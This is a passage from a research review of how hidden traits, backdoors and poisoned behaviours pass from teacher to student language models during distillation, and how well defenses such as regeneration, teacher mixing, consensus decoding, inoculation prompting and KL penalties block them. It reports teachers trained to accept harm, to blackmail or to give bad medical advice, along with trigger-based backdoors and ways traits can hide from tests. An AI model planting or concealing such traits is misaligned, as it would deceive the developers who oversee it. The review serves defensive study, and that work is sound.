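Most tests of planted traits include a clean control, which is a student trained on answers to the same prompts from the teacher without its planted trait. If that teacher is the trusted model, the control is the same as a student trained on fully regenerated data, so residual transmission is zero by definition. These tests can show how much of the trait the original data transmitted and whether some kinds of data are safe to keep without regenerating.

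In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people for the sake of an operational goal. They then trained students from other base models on its correct answers to science and mathematics questions, and tested them on ManagerBench, where an agent must choose between its objective and someone's safety. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 31.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.6% when the original Qwen3-32B had written the answers. For a Granite-4.1-8B student, the figures were 28.1% and 44.7%. Accuracy on held-out questions didn't differ significantly.

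In this experiment, correct answers to technical questions carried the trait to students in two other model families. A builder who regenerates only the open-ended responses, and keeps the suspect teacher's technical answers because an automatic check can confirm they are right, may therefore still pass on the trait.

### What can the reused prompts still carry?

The equation at the start of this section leaves one term, $I(Z;X)$, and a suspect teacher can influence the prompts in several ways. For example, it may affect which prompts survive filtering. In Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, a filter removed visibly unsafe behavior from the output of biased agents. In three runs, 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 original prompts had any examples left, while all 60 survived for teachers without the bias. Regenerating responses only for the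 surviving prompts would therefore keep a list of topics partly determined by the bias. The risk is probably modest, since the trait still transferred at larger model sizes where the filter kept most of the data. It is also easy to avoid by regenerating responses for the full list of prompts.

Someone could also choose the prompts deliberately. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, planted preferences, personas and even a foreign language in models purely by selecting examples from an ordinary dataset. Each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains, the method gives a model a system prompt $s$, such as one telling it to be extremely sycophantic, and scores each example by how much $s$ strengthens the model's preference for $y^+$:

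$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+\mid x,s)}{p(y^-\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Models trained on the examples with the highest length-adjusted scores showed more of the trait than models trained on a random subset. The effect didn't require a biased teacher to write any of the text, and it carried over to models with other architectures. But the method selects prompts and responses together, and regeneration would discard the responses. These experiments don't show whether the choice of prompts alone would have any effect.

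Prompts that the suspect model wrote are a more direct risk. A model that favors the United Kingdom might write many questions about what makes Britain admirable, and a neutral model would answer them with praise. In a long conversation, the prompt for each reply also includes the teacher's earlier replies, so the builder has to regenerate those too. Google DeepMind raises the possibility that a set of strange prompts, such as one made up entirely of trick questions, could lead a student to generalize oddly even if the responses are flawless. Its negative-emotion result is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, and neither its experiments nor Conmy's compared prompts from a biased model with prompts from a neutral one.

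Full regeneration can counter conditional behaviors. An attacker can put a trigger phrase into some prompts and have the teacher respond with the planted behavior. A trusted model that has never learned the trigger will answer those prompts normally, and the student may learn to ignore the phrase. If only selected responses are regenerated, the others can still teach the student the planted behavior.

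If the prompts don't contain the trigger, sampled text seems to carry very little of the behavior even before it is regenerated. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. The trigger that transferred best combined the common words "name", "difference" and "many". The teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests, but students trained on their answers to ordinary instructions refused at most 3%. Students trained on the teachers' output probabilities for the same instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%. The study measured what the original responses transmit, so the claim that regeneration removes the behavior from a dataset full of triggers is still an untested inference.

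### Which model, and which prompts?

A model can be trustworthy on one trait but not another. In Conmy's experiments, Qwen3.5-9B was the trusted model in the blackmail test and the censoring teacher in the China test. Gemma-3-27B supplied the honest answers about China and was the distressed teacher in the negative emotion test. Regenerating the blackmail data with Qwen might therefore have added some censorship, which a test for blackmail would not have detected.

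The trusted model can influence the student as much as the trait it is supposed to remove. Tang and Yen had other models reword the unmodified Qwen3-32B's answers, then trained a Qwen2.5-7B student on the results. The student's harm avoidance fell 14.5 points below its level before training when Ministral-8B did the rewording, and rose 18.6 points above that level when Granite-4.1-8B did. A model that writes whole answers can influence the student more than one that only rewords them, so the trusted model should pass tests for more than the suspected trait.

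Targeted swaps also require a guess about which prompts matter. Date prompts predictably affect date confusion, but Conmy notes that the connection between role-play and blackmail wasn't obvious beforehand. A builder can search for such connections by swapping the responses in one component of the dataset at a time, but each guess requires another round of training and testing. The builder also needs a known trait to measure, so the search can't find traits that nobody suspects.

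Replacing only some of the responses might even make a trait harder to detect. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples with a different instruction can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, apparently because the contrast lets the student tie the bad behavior to a particular context. Replacing only the role-play responses creates a similar contrast, and a student could learn to behave well in role-play while keeping the teacher's habits elsewhere. Google DeepMind and Conmy wouldn't have seen this, because they tested their swaps in the scenarios where they had first seen the trait. Regenerating every response avoids the contrast and the need to guess which responses to replace, but the builder loses any skill that the suspect teacher had and the trusted model lacks.

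## Does mixing several teachers dilute the trait?

A builder who wants a suspect teacher's skill can keep some of its responses and take the rest from other teachers. The builder hopes that all the teachers pass on the skill, while each teacher's traits affect only part of the data and push the student in a different direction from the other teachers' traits. The builder doesn't need to know what the trait is or which teacher has it. Mixing has worked well on number lists and less reliably on prose, and it can't remove a trait that all the teachers share.

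### How much should mixing help?

Suppose that training on data from teacher $i$ alone would change the student by $g + t_i$, where $g$ is the skill that all the teachers have and $t_i$ is the effect of this teacher's traits. If the effects simply average, a student trained on equal parts from $k$ teachers changes by

$$g + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i.$$

If all $k$ teachers have the skill, mixing their data keeps the skill at full strength and shrinks each trait to $1/k$ of its former strength. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) mixed in answers from the weaker student itself, and both the trait and the skill declined.

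The teachers' effects may not simply average, either. Suppose that one teacher in four is biased toward pandas, that a clean control names the panda 5% of the time, and that a student trained only on the biased teacher's data names it 45% of the time. The table uses invented figures to show three ways a student trained on the mixture could respond to the biased share of the data.

| Student's response | No biased teacher | One of four | Two of four | All four |
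|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the biased share | 5% | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| None below a 30% share, full effect from 60% | 5% | 5% | 32% | 45% |
| Full effect from a 20% share | 5% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

With one biased teacher, residual transmission is 25% in the first row, zero in the second and 100% in the third. Mixing could therefore block transmission completely or not at all, depending on a curve the builder usually hasn't measured.

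Even if each trait is diluted in proportion to its teacher's share of the data, the student gets a quarter of each trait if the other three teachers also have traits of their own. Four weak preferences for different animals may hardly matter, but a student could also end up slightly censored, slightly inclined to blackmail and slightly prone to distress.

### What happens when the biased share falls?

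For number lists, the evidence suggests that transfer depends on a threshold. Prasanna and colleagues report that combining data from teachers with different biases inhibited transfer in tests by Schrodi and colleagues. According to Clarke and colleagues, transfer nearly disappeared when an unbiased teacher wrote 25% of the data. The biased teacher still wrote the other 75%, so one biased teacher among four should have very little effect under the same conditions.

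A likely reason is that, as noted earlier, relatively few tokens carry much of the signal in number lists. A second teacher's data contain contrary examples for those tokens, which make the pattern harder for the student to learn even if they don't outnumber the biased examples.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts also report experiments with diluted number lists. They kept each dataset at 10,000 lists and replaced some of the biased ones with either random numbers or lists from the same model without its animal preference. The student's preference grew with the share of biased lists. But they trained every student at the learning rate that had worked best on undiluted data, so tuning the rate to each mixture might have transferred more of the preference.

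A trait is harder to dilute safely in prose because some examples carry far more of it than others. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini rate the Alpaca prompts by how many different good answers each one allowed, then built datasets from the answers of a teacher that favored Catholicism. A Gemma-3 student trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts named Catholicism more than 50% of the time. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts, the rate stayed below 20%.

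The same experiments showed that the share of biased examples mattered more than their number, so a builder who wants to keep all of a teacher's responses should be able to weaken the trait by adding enough data from other teachers. But a teacher that writes a quarter of the responses could supply most of the signal if it answers all the open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, while the other teachers answer narrow ones, such as arithmetic questions. The experiments also found that biased answers to open-ended prompts had a significantly stronger effect when the rest of the dataset consisted of the biased teacher's answers to narrow questions than when it consisted of clean data.

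Student models still learned a conditional preference when half of their training examples were clean. Draganov and colleagues mixed 25,000 clean examples with 25,000 whose prompts had faint pro-Reagan cues and whose answers had faint pro-Catholic ones. Students trained on the mixture named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it didn't.

The number of biased examples can matter as well as their share. Feng and colleagues found that more data from the same biased teacher strengthened transfer, with the biased share fixed at 100%. For conventional backdoors, Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data accompanied them. Traits in the same dataset can also respond differently to mixing, as date confusion and blackmail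 did in Google DeepMind's random mixtures of data from two teachers.

Clean examples from other teachers can even strengthen a trait, through the contrast effect described earlier. Clarke and colleagues warn that this could happen when a developer distills several specialized models into one. If only the medical teacher has an unwanted trait, the student may learn to show it only on medical questions, and a general test would miss it. They suggest removing templates and tags that identify the source of each example, but they haven't tested this. Assigning prompts to teachers at random would also break the link between teacher and subject, and it would prevent a biased teacher from answering all the open-ended prompts. But the developer could then no longer send each prompt to the teacher best at answering it.

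### Can the other sources veto a trait?

Averaging weakens a trait that only one teacher has, but it doesn't block it. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose keeping only what the sources agree on. Their method needs separate datasets for the same task and a record of which examples came from which source. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each source's dataset.
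2. Give all the copies the same prompt and write a new response one token at a time, using a rule that combines their predictions.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the new responses.

This is a form of regeneration in which a committee of teachers replaces the trusted model. The student is a single model, so running it takes no more compute than running any other student of that size.

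The simplest rule gives each possible token $v$ the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it,

$$s(v) = \min_i \pi_i(v),$$

and then rescales these scores to add up to 1. Here $\pi_i(v)$ is the probability from copy $i$. A second rule, the base-relative minimum, starts from the base model's probabilities. It changes a token's score only if every copy has moved the probability in the same direction, and then by the smallest of those changes. It also rescales the result.

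Suppose the base model and three of four copies name the panda 4% of the time, while the fourth names it 60% of the time and gives proportionally less probability to every other animal. Averaging the four copies gives the panda 18%. Under the minimum rule, the panda's score is 4%, but the fourth copy lowers the other animals' combined score to 40%, so after rescaling the panda gets 4/44, or about 9%. The base-relative rule gives exactly 4%, because three of the copies haven't changed.

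Under the minimum rule, a token's score before rescaling can't exceed the lowest probability that any source gives it. This guarantee doesn't cover the final probability, as the example shows, let alone the finished student's behavior. Narang and colleagues also prove that penalizing the student for differing from each copy would not produce a veto. On its own, such a penalty leads the student to an arithmetic or geometric average of the copies' predictions, so part of one source's bias remains.

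A test of the method on hidden preferences used two data sources. Both taught Qwen3-8B to end its answers with a joke, and each also included number lists from a model with a secret favorite animal, the panda in one source and the eagle in the other. The student trained with the base-relative rule added the joke line to 86% of its answers. It named the panda 5.2% of the time and the eagle 19.6%, compared with 4.6% and 19.8% for the base model. Students trained on the pooled data kept more of the preferences, as did a model made by averaging the two sets of weight changes.

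A second experiment used openly harmful data. Four copies of Qwen2.5-7B learned to classify requests to a voice assistant. One, two or three of them also learned to give bad medical advice, and the rest learned to give good advice. The three students trained with the base-relative rule classified 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, up from 65.8% for the base model. They gave bad advice in 4, 3 and 2 of 80 answers with one, two and three bad teachers, respectively, so the method worked even when most of the teachers were bad.

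The method therefore doesn't need a clean majority. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes it as a defense for cases where a minority of the datasets carry the trait, which understates what it can do. Narang and colleagues assume only that more sources teach the skill than teach any one unwanted behavior. If the rule requires unanimity, one clean source can block a trait, but one source that fails to teach the skill can also block the skill. When only three of four sources taught the joke, the minimum rule produced no joke lines in 128 answers.

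Narang and colleagues address this with a quorum. With a quorum of three, each token's score is the third-highest probability among the four copies. This restored the joke line in 104 of 128 answers, but it also weakened the protection against shared harm. In the medical experiment, the number of bad answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one bad source to 13 with two and 36 with three. A quorum of three doesn't fully block two bad sources because, when the sources split evenly, neither the safe nor the bad wording has a high probability in a third copy. Both therefore score low, and rescaling then lets some of the bad advice through.

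The final training step can also lose some of the protection. In another test, five of six sources contained bad medical advice. Out of 320 answers, the base model gave bad advice in 3, the base-relative committee in 5, the student trained on the committee's responses in 12, and a student trained on the pooled data in 28. With the pooled student as the undefended case and the base model as the baseline, residual transmission is 8% for the committee and 36% for its student. Narang and colleagues caution that the runs were not fully matched, so some of the gap between the committee and its student may have other causes.

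These results are promising, but they come from small models and datasets that the researchers built to differ in convenient ways. In the experiments where most sources were biased, the biased data contained visibly harmful advice. The experiment with hidden preferences had only two sources, each with a preference for a different animal, so it doesn't show what happens when most sources carry the same hidden trait.

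### What if the teachers share a trait?

Suppose each teacher's trait effect $t_i$ has the same length $\tau$, and the average cosine similarity between pairs of them is $\rho$. The combined effect in an equal mixture then has length

$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\rho}.$$

With four unrelated teachers ($\rho=0$), the combined effect is half as long as that of one teacher, rather than a quarter, because the remnants of four different traits add up. If $\rho=0.5$, four teachers leave 79% of the length and a hundred still leave 71%, so finding less similar teachers works better than adding more.

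Teachers can come to resemble each other if one trained on another's outputs or both trained on the same synthetic dataset. For instance, Olmo 3 learned partly from QwQ-32B's responses, so a builder who mixes data from the two may get some of QwQ's traits from both. If three of four teachers have inherited the same trait and each supplies an equal share of the data, the trait can affect 75% of the data instead of 25%. Using teachers with different base models doesn't rule this out, because a trait expressed in the meaning of text can pass between model families.

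Prasanna and colleagues doubt that developers will often have several equally capable teachers with uncorrelated biases. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but it seems reasonable for the strongest models, since there are few to choose from. Developers can roughly estimate how much the candidate teachers' biases overlap by giving them the same tests, though this covers only traits that someone thought to test for.

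Several datasets can also come from a single teacher without the builder knowing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* deliberately uses such datasets to find hidden traits. The method assumes that when one biased teacher writes data for many different tasks, the task-specific parts of the students' weight changes cancel out on average, while the trait remains. A builder who buys data from four vendors that all used the same teacher would recreate these conditions by accident. A consensus rule would make matters worse, because it would treat the trait as something independent sources agree on.

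An attacker could create this kind of agreement on purpose. Narang and colleagues point out that one actor can pose as several sources, and they haven't tested sources that tailor their data to a known consensus rule. A project that accepts anonymous contributions would need to establish who supplied each dataset and which model wrote it before counting the datasets as separate votes.

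## Can changes to the student's training block the trait?

A developer who has to use a teacher's responses as they are can still change how the student trains on them. If the developer knows the trait, they can add an explicit request for it to the training prompts, so that the student doesn't learn to show it by default. If the trait is unknown, the developer can keep the student close to its original behavior or look for a change that many training runs share. These methods have worked well against preferences for particular animals, but some common ways of restraining a student make it inherit more of the trait.

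### Asking for the trait

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed training the student with a system prompt that requests the unwanted trait, then leaving the prompt out when people use the student. They first trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the student answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. A second dataset was half Spanish and half French. When only the Spanish half had the prompt, the student reliably answered in French.

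The explanation that Tan and colleagues favor is that the prompt makes the trait unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the student's general behavior. If the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt $s$, and the student starts from the same weights $\theta_0$, one can show this exactly. The teacher's responses are samples from $p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)$. If the student also sees $s$ during training, its average gradient at the start is

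$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The student already predicts this teacher perfectly, so on average it has nothing to learn, apart from small effects of filtering. A teacher with a skill the student lacks would still produce a gradient for that skill. If the trait comes from the teacher's training instead of a prompt, no system prompt is likely to reproduce it exactly, so the student may still learn some of it.

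The prompt has to describe the trait, but only roughly. Tan and colleagues trained students on three narrow datasets that cause broad misalignment: insecure code, cheating at tasks, and strange artistic tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three. For insecure code, a prompt about subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical prompt about writing code, with no mention of errors, did not. The students still wrote insecure code because the prompt targeted the broader misalignment.

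A vague description was also enough against a backdoor. The training data contained 6,000 insecure programs with a trigger in the request and 6,000 secure ones without it. A prompt that described the assistant as evil only when the request contained "an unusual token" largely disabled the backdoor. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger worked much less well. A developer who suspects a backdoor could therefore use this defense without finding the trigger or the poisoned examples.

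There is less evidence that inoculation blocks subliminal transfer. Tan and colleagues describe their results as "signs of life", though Prasanna and colleagues later found that inoculation substantially reduced the transfer of animal preferences alongside math skill. In principle, inoculation should also work on subtle semantic cues, because a prompt declaring a love of Britain makes a mention of a tweed cloak as unsurprising as a biased digit.

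The main worry about inoculation is that the student still learns the trait but shows it only under certain prompts. Inoculated students trained on insecure code still gave broadly misaligned answers when tested with the prompt "You write insecure code". That prompt had not appeared in training and doesn't ask for broader misbehavior. Inoculating only the suspect examples could also create the kind of contrast that strengthened the bad behavior in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

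Removing a system prompt can also hide a trait that the prompt never mentioned. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. They traced the effect to the tokens that training and testing share. Most of the learned preference for cats or eagles appeared when they switched on the LoRA adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, and very little appeared when they switched it on everywhere except that word.

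An inoculated student may therefore appear free of the trait only because its test prompt differs from its training prompt. To rule this out, a researcher can train another student with an irrelevant prompt and remove that prompt for the test too. The failed prompt about writing code served as this control in the insecure-code experiment, so the description of the trait did matter there.

Someone who publishes a dataset but doesn't control the training can still use inoculation, because the prompt is part of the data. Users who replace the system prompts with their own will lose the protection, perhaps without noticing.

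### Can a developer remove the part of the update that carries the trait?

Another option is to find the trait's direction in the model's activations and remove it. Blank and colleagues calculated this direction in the teacher by averaging its activations with and without the prompt that gave it the trait. Removing the direction while the teacher generates data requires access to the teacher's internals and a prompt that produces the trait, so this method suits a developer who owns the teacher and knows which trait to remove.

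The developer can also correct the student after training. Let $h_0$ and $h$ be the activations of the original and trained models on the same text, and $\hat v$ the direction of the average change that training caused. The correction is

$$h' = h - \big[(h-h_0)\cdot\hat v\big]\hat v.$$

The correction undoes the change along $\hat v$ and leaves everything else alone. In the experiments of Blank and colleagues, it removed more than half of the acquired preference. Calculating $\hat v$ doesn't require knowing what the trait is, although they chose the best layer by testing for the trait. But their students trained only on numbers, so there was little else to learn. If a student also learned mathematics, the average change would include some of what it learned about mathematics, and the correction would remove that too.

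Schrodi and colleagues took a more selective approach. They targeted what they call divergence tokens, the few places in a number list, mentioned earlier, where the teacher's bias affects what it writes. Suppose an owl-loving teacher continues a list with 654 and 823. If cat-loving and wolf-loving teachers would also have written 654, that number carries no information about the animal. If they would have written 821 instead of 823, the last digit is a divergence token. The defense leaves such tokens in the text but drops them from the loss:

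$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a divergence token and 1 for any other. According to Nief and colleagues, this eliminated the transfer.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* lists masking among the methods that require knowledge of the trait, but strictly it requires a version of the teacher without the trait to compare against. Researchers can make one by changing the system prompt. A developer who downloads a suspect teacher usually doesn't have one, and a developer who had one could use it to write the data instead.

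The developer could use the untrained student as the comparison without needing to know the trait. This works when the teacher and student differ only in the trait. If the teacher is also better at mathematics, many of the tokens where the two models disagree will be in steps where the student would have made a mistake. Masking those tokens would stop the student from learning what the developer wanted to teach it.

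### Holding the student back early in training

Liminal training, the method of Yanagisawa and colleagues mentioned earlier, assumes nothing about the trait. It adds a KL penalty to the usual loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L(\theta,t) = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda(t)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta\big).$$

The second term is zero when the student and its original model give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. Yanagisawa and colleagues soften both sets of probabilities, then compute the term at each token of the teacher's responses. They train for three epochs, or passes through the data. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 throughout the first epoch, then falls steadily to 0.5 at the end of the second and 0 at the end of the third.

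Ignoring the softening, it is easy to work out what the student aims for. If the teacher writes a token with probability $q$ and the original student would have written it with probability $p_0$, the loss at a fixed $\lambda$ is lowest at

$$p = \frac{q+\lambda p_0}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose the teacher writes a 7 at a given position 30% of the time and the original student does so 20% of the time. The student's training target is 25% in the first epoch and reaches 30% by the end of training, so the penalty only delays the student's move toward the teacher. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why the trait mostly fails to catch up once the penalty is gone.

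The experiment tested five students on math solutions from teachers that each favored one of eight animals. In the table, trait gain is the average increase in the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal, and math gain is the increase in accuracy on GSM8K. Both are in percentage points.

| Student | Trait gain, ordinary | Trait gain, liminal | Math gain, ordinary | Math gain, liminal |
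|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.07 | 0.03 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.03 | −0.11 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | −0.14 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.32 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.32 | 4.14 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| Average | 3.32 | 0.85 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

The clean controls changed by −0.17 points on average, so residual transmission is about 29%. This result mostly reflects Gemma, which accounts for four fifths of the total trait gain under ordinary training. The other students acquired so little of the trait that there was little to block. The average loss in math was small, but Llama lost more than seven points.

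The results on number lists are stronger. The average trait gain fell from 3.0 points to 0.2, about 6% of the original transfer. In one of the larger effects, data from a panda-loving teacher raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of naming the panda from 16.6% to 59.1% under ordinary training, but liminal training left it at 15.9%. Averaging over checkpoints could make a method that only delays a trait look better than it is, but in most of these runs the trait stayed near its starting level throughout.

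But number lists teach no useful skill, so this test can't show whether the penalty blocked the trait selectively or just stopped the student from learning much at all from the numbers. The math test is more informative, but it was fairly easy. Each student learned from a copy of itself, and even the clean controls gained 25.2 points from solutions the student's own model had written. Some of that gain probably came from learning the required answer format rather than new mathematics.

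A harder test used a different teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, which solved the math problems in French. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time on average. After liminal training, it did so 5.5% of the time, the same as before training. Its math accuracy rose from 29.3% to 51.8% with liminal training and to 59.1% with ordinary training, so the penalty reduced the gain by about a quarter. Answering in French is not a hidden trait, but the test shows that a student can learn from a text without picking up all of its traits.

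The timing of the penalty mattered a great deal in this test:

| When the penalty applied | Answers in French | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full strength, then declining (liminal) | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the penalty only in the first epoch arguably gave the best result, since it kept most of the skill and blocked nearly all of the French. Applying it only in the last epoch did badly at both.

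Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried simpler defenses on the math data. Stopping training once the validation loss leveled off didn't prevent the transfer. Freezing the early layers, where Schrodi and colleagues had found much of the effect, reduced it only partly, and each extra frozen layer lowered math accuracy further. Rewording the prompts often failed too, but the researchers reworded only the standard instructions around each problem, so a more thorough rewording might do better.

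### Why do some restraints strengthen transfer?

Feng and colleagues found that several common limits on how much the student can change, including low LoRA rank, strengthened the inherited trait instead of weakening it.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at middling ranks, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, but they trained all the students at one learning rate. The lowest ranks need much larger learning rates, so when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. Even a preference for kangaroos, which Cloud and colleagues had been unable to transfer to the same model, transferred at rank 1.

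These results are closer to a worst case than to a typical training run, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer. A developer would more likely choose the rate that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. Under that rule, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred most at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. The two rules gave similar results on the filtered prose from Draganov and colleagues. A publisher whose users will choose their own learning rates therefore shouldn't rely on safe-looking results from a single rate.

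Penalties on the weights also led the student to pick up the trait. An L2 penalty shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, while an L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount and sets many weights to zero. In one run without a penalty, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher never named the cat as its favorite animal. It did so 78% of the time with an L2 penalty and 80% with an L1 penalty.

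More unique data also strengthened transfer, but repeating the same data had less effect. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 lists for 40 epochs. The students memorized the lists within a few epochs, but their preference for cats kept rising slowly. Even so, the higher-rank students ended with a weaker preference than two epochs on 25,800 different lists produced. Prasanna and colleagues similarly found that more epochs on fewer examples reduced transfer.

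The explanation that Feng and colleagues propose is that limits of this kind favor simple solutions, and that a preference is a simple way to fit the teacher's data. A rough model shows how this could work. Suppose the teacher's preference has strength 1 and shifts the digits in every list by a small amount $a$. The student can match the shift by acquiring the preference at strength $b$, or by memorizing list $i$ with a separate weight $w_i$, so it needs $ab+w_i=a$ for each list. If training finds the smallest total change, measured by $b^2+\sum_i w_i^2$, then with $n$ different lists

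$$b = \frac{na^2}{1+na^2}.$$

With $a=0.01$, the student acquires 9% of the preference from 1,000 lists, 50% from 10,000 and 98% from 500,000. Repeating a list doesn't increase $n$, which counts only distinct lists. To memorize the lists, the student needs a separate correction for each new one, while a single preference can account for all of them. A low-rank student has little room for these corrections, so it relies more on the preference.

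The students' weights partly support this account. The L2 penalty reduced the rank-128 student's update from the equivalent of about 37 directions to between one and two, and the strongest direction alone carried most of the preference. Traits that need more directions should behave differently, and early results suggest they do. The French backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, and letter counting transferred about equally at every rank from 1 to 128.

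Full fine-tuning transferred traits the least in almost every comparison. In one experiment on the filtered prose favoring Catholicism, a fully fine-tuned student named Catholicism 14% of the time, compared with 53% for a rank-2 LoRA student. But full fine-tuning isn't a dependable defense. Transfer was still strong with 500,000 lists, as described earlier, and in the letter-counting test fully fine-tuned students made about half the gain of the LoRA students.

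Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, doesn't reliably block the trait. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, and concluded that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Feng and colleagues also found no transfer with plain gradient descent when they trained for 30 epochs on the same 10,000 lists. But when they used 100,000 different lists and the same number of training steps, the preference did transfer.

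### Do the two findings conflict?

Restraining the student reduced transfer in Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments but increased it in Feng and colleagues'. The most likely reason is that the two groups restrained different things. A low rank or a weight penalty gives the student fewer ways to reach the same target, the teacher's text, whereas a KL penalty on the student's predictions changes the target.

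In the rough model above, a penalty with $\lambda=1$ halves the shift that the student is trained to match in each list, from $a$ to $a/2$. This also halves the preference it acquires, however many lists there are. Limiting memorization, by contrast, pushes the student toward the preference without changing what it is trained to match.

One experiment by Feng and colleagues complicates this explanation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and has its own form of KL penalty, with strength $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 increased transfer, but at 0.64 some or all of the increase disappeared.

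The parameter $\beta$ works differently from $\lambda$, though. If $m$ is how much further the student favors the preferred response than its original model did, measured in log-probability, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

To bring $\sigma(\beta m)$ to 0.9, the student needs a shift of about 55 when $\beta$ is 0.04, 14 when it is 0.16 and 3.4 when it is 0.64. A small $\beta$ therefore requires much larger changes, and with $\beta$ at 0.02 or below, students became incoherent or barely acquired the preference. The first increase in $\beta$ may have helped the trait transfer by making training more stable. The later decline is the expected effect of a strong restraint on predictions. In supervised fine-tuning, Yanagisawa and colleagues tried constant penalties from 0.0001 to 10 and found that transfer rose steadily as the penalty weakened.

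The two findings are probably compatible, but liminal training is untested under the conditions where Feng and colleagues saw the most transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested it with 7,500 number lists at rank 8 and at most 1,024 math solutions at rank 64. Because the penalty fades to zero, a student trained on 500,000 different lists might still have enough time and data to acquire the trait. Training rank-1 students on a large dataset, with the learning rate tuned for transfer, would be a good test of whether the protection lasts.

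### Finding what many updates share

Liminal training may block a trait, but it doesn't reveal what the trait was. STIFLE, the method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, tries to do both. Liminal training and full regeneration don't require knowledge of the trait, although the paper says that all earlier defenses do. Unlike those two methods, STIFLE gives developers a direction in the student's weights that they can examine.

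The method needs one teacher to write datasets for $m$ different tasks. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and records the change in weights, $\Delta_j$. The average change $\bar\Delta$ and the scatter matrix $S$, which measures how the changes vary between tasks, are

$$\bar\Delta=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Delta_j, \qquad S=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top.$$

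STIFLE's estimate of the trait's direction is $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, rescaled to length 1. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions that vary a lot between tasks and keeps those that vary little. The method assumes that the teacher's trait is about equally strong in every dataset, while different tasks, such as coding and summarizing news, require different skills.

Suppose the weights have only two directions, one for the trait and one for a skill, and four students change as follows:

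| Training task | Change along trait | Change along skill |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.1 | 6 |
| Math | 0.9 | 6 |
| Summaries | 1.1 | 2 |
| Lists of names | 0.9 | 2 |

The average change is $(1,4)$, which points mostly toward the skill. The variance is 0.01 along the trait and 4 along the skill, and the two don't vary together, so

$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}100\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

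The estimate points less than one degree away from the trait, even though the skill accounts for most of every student's change.

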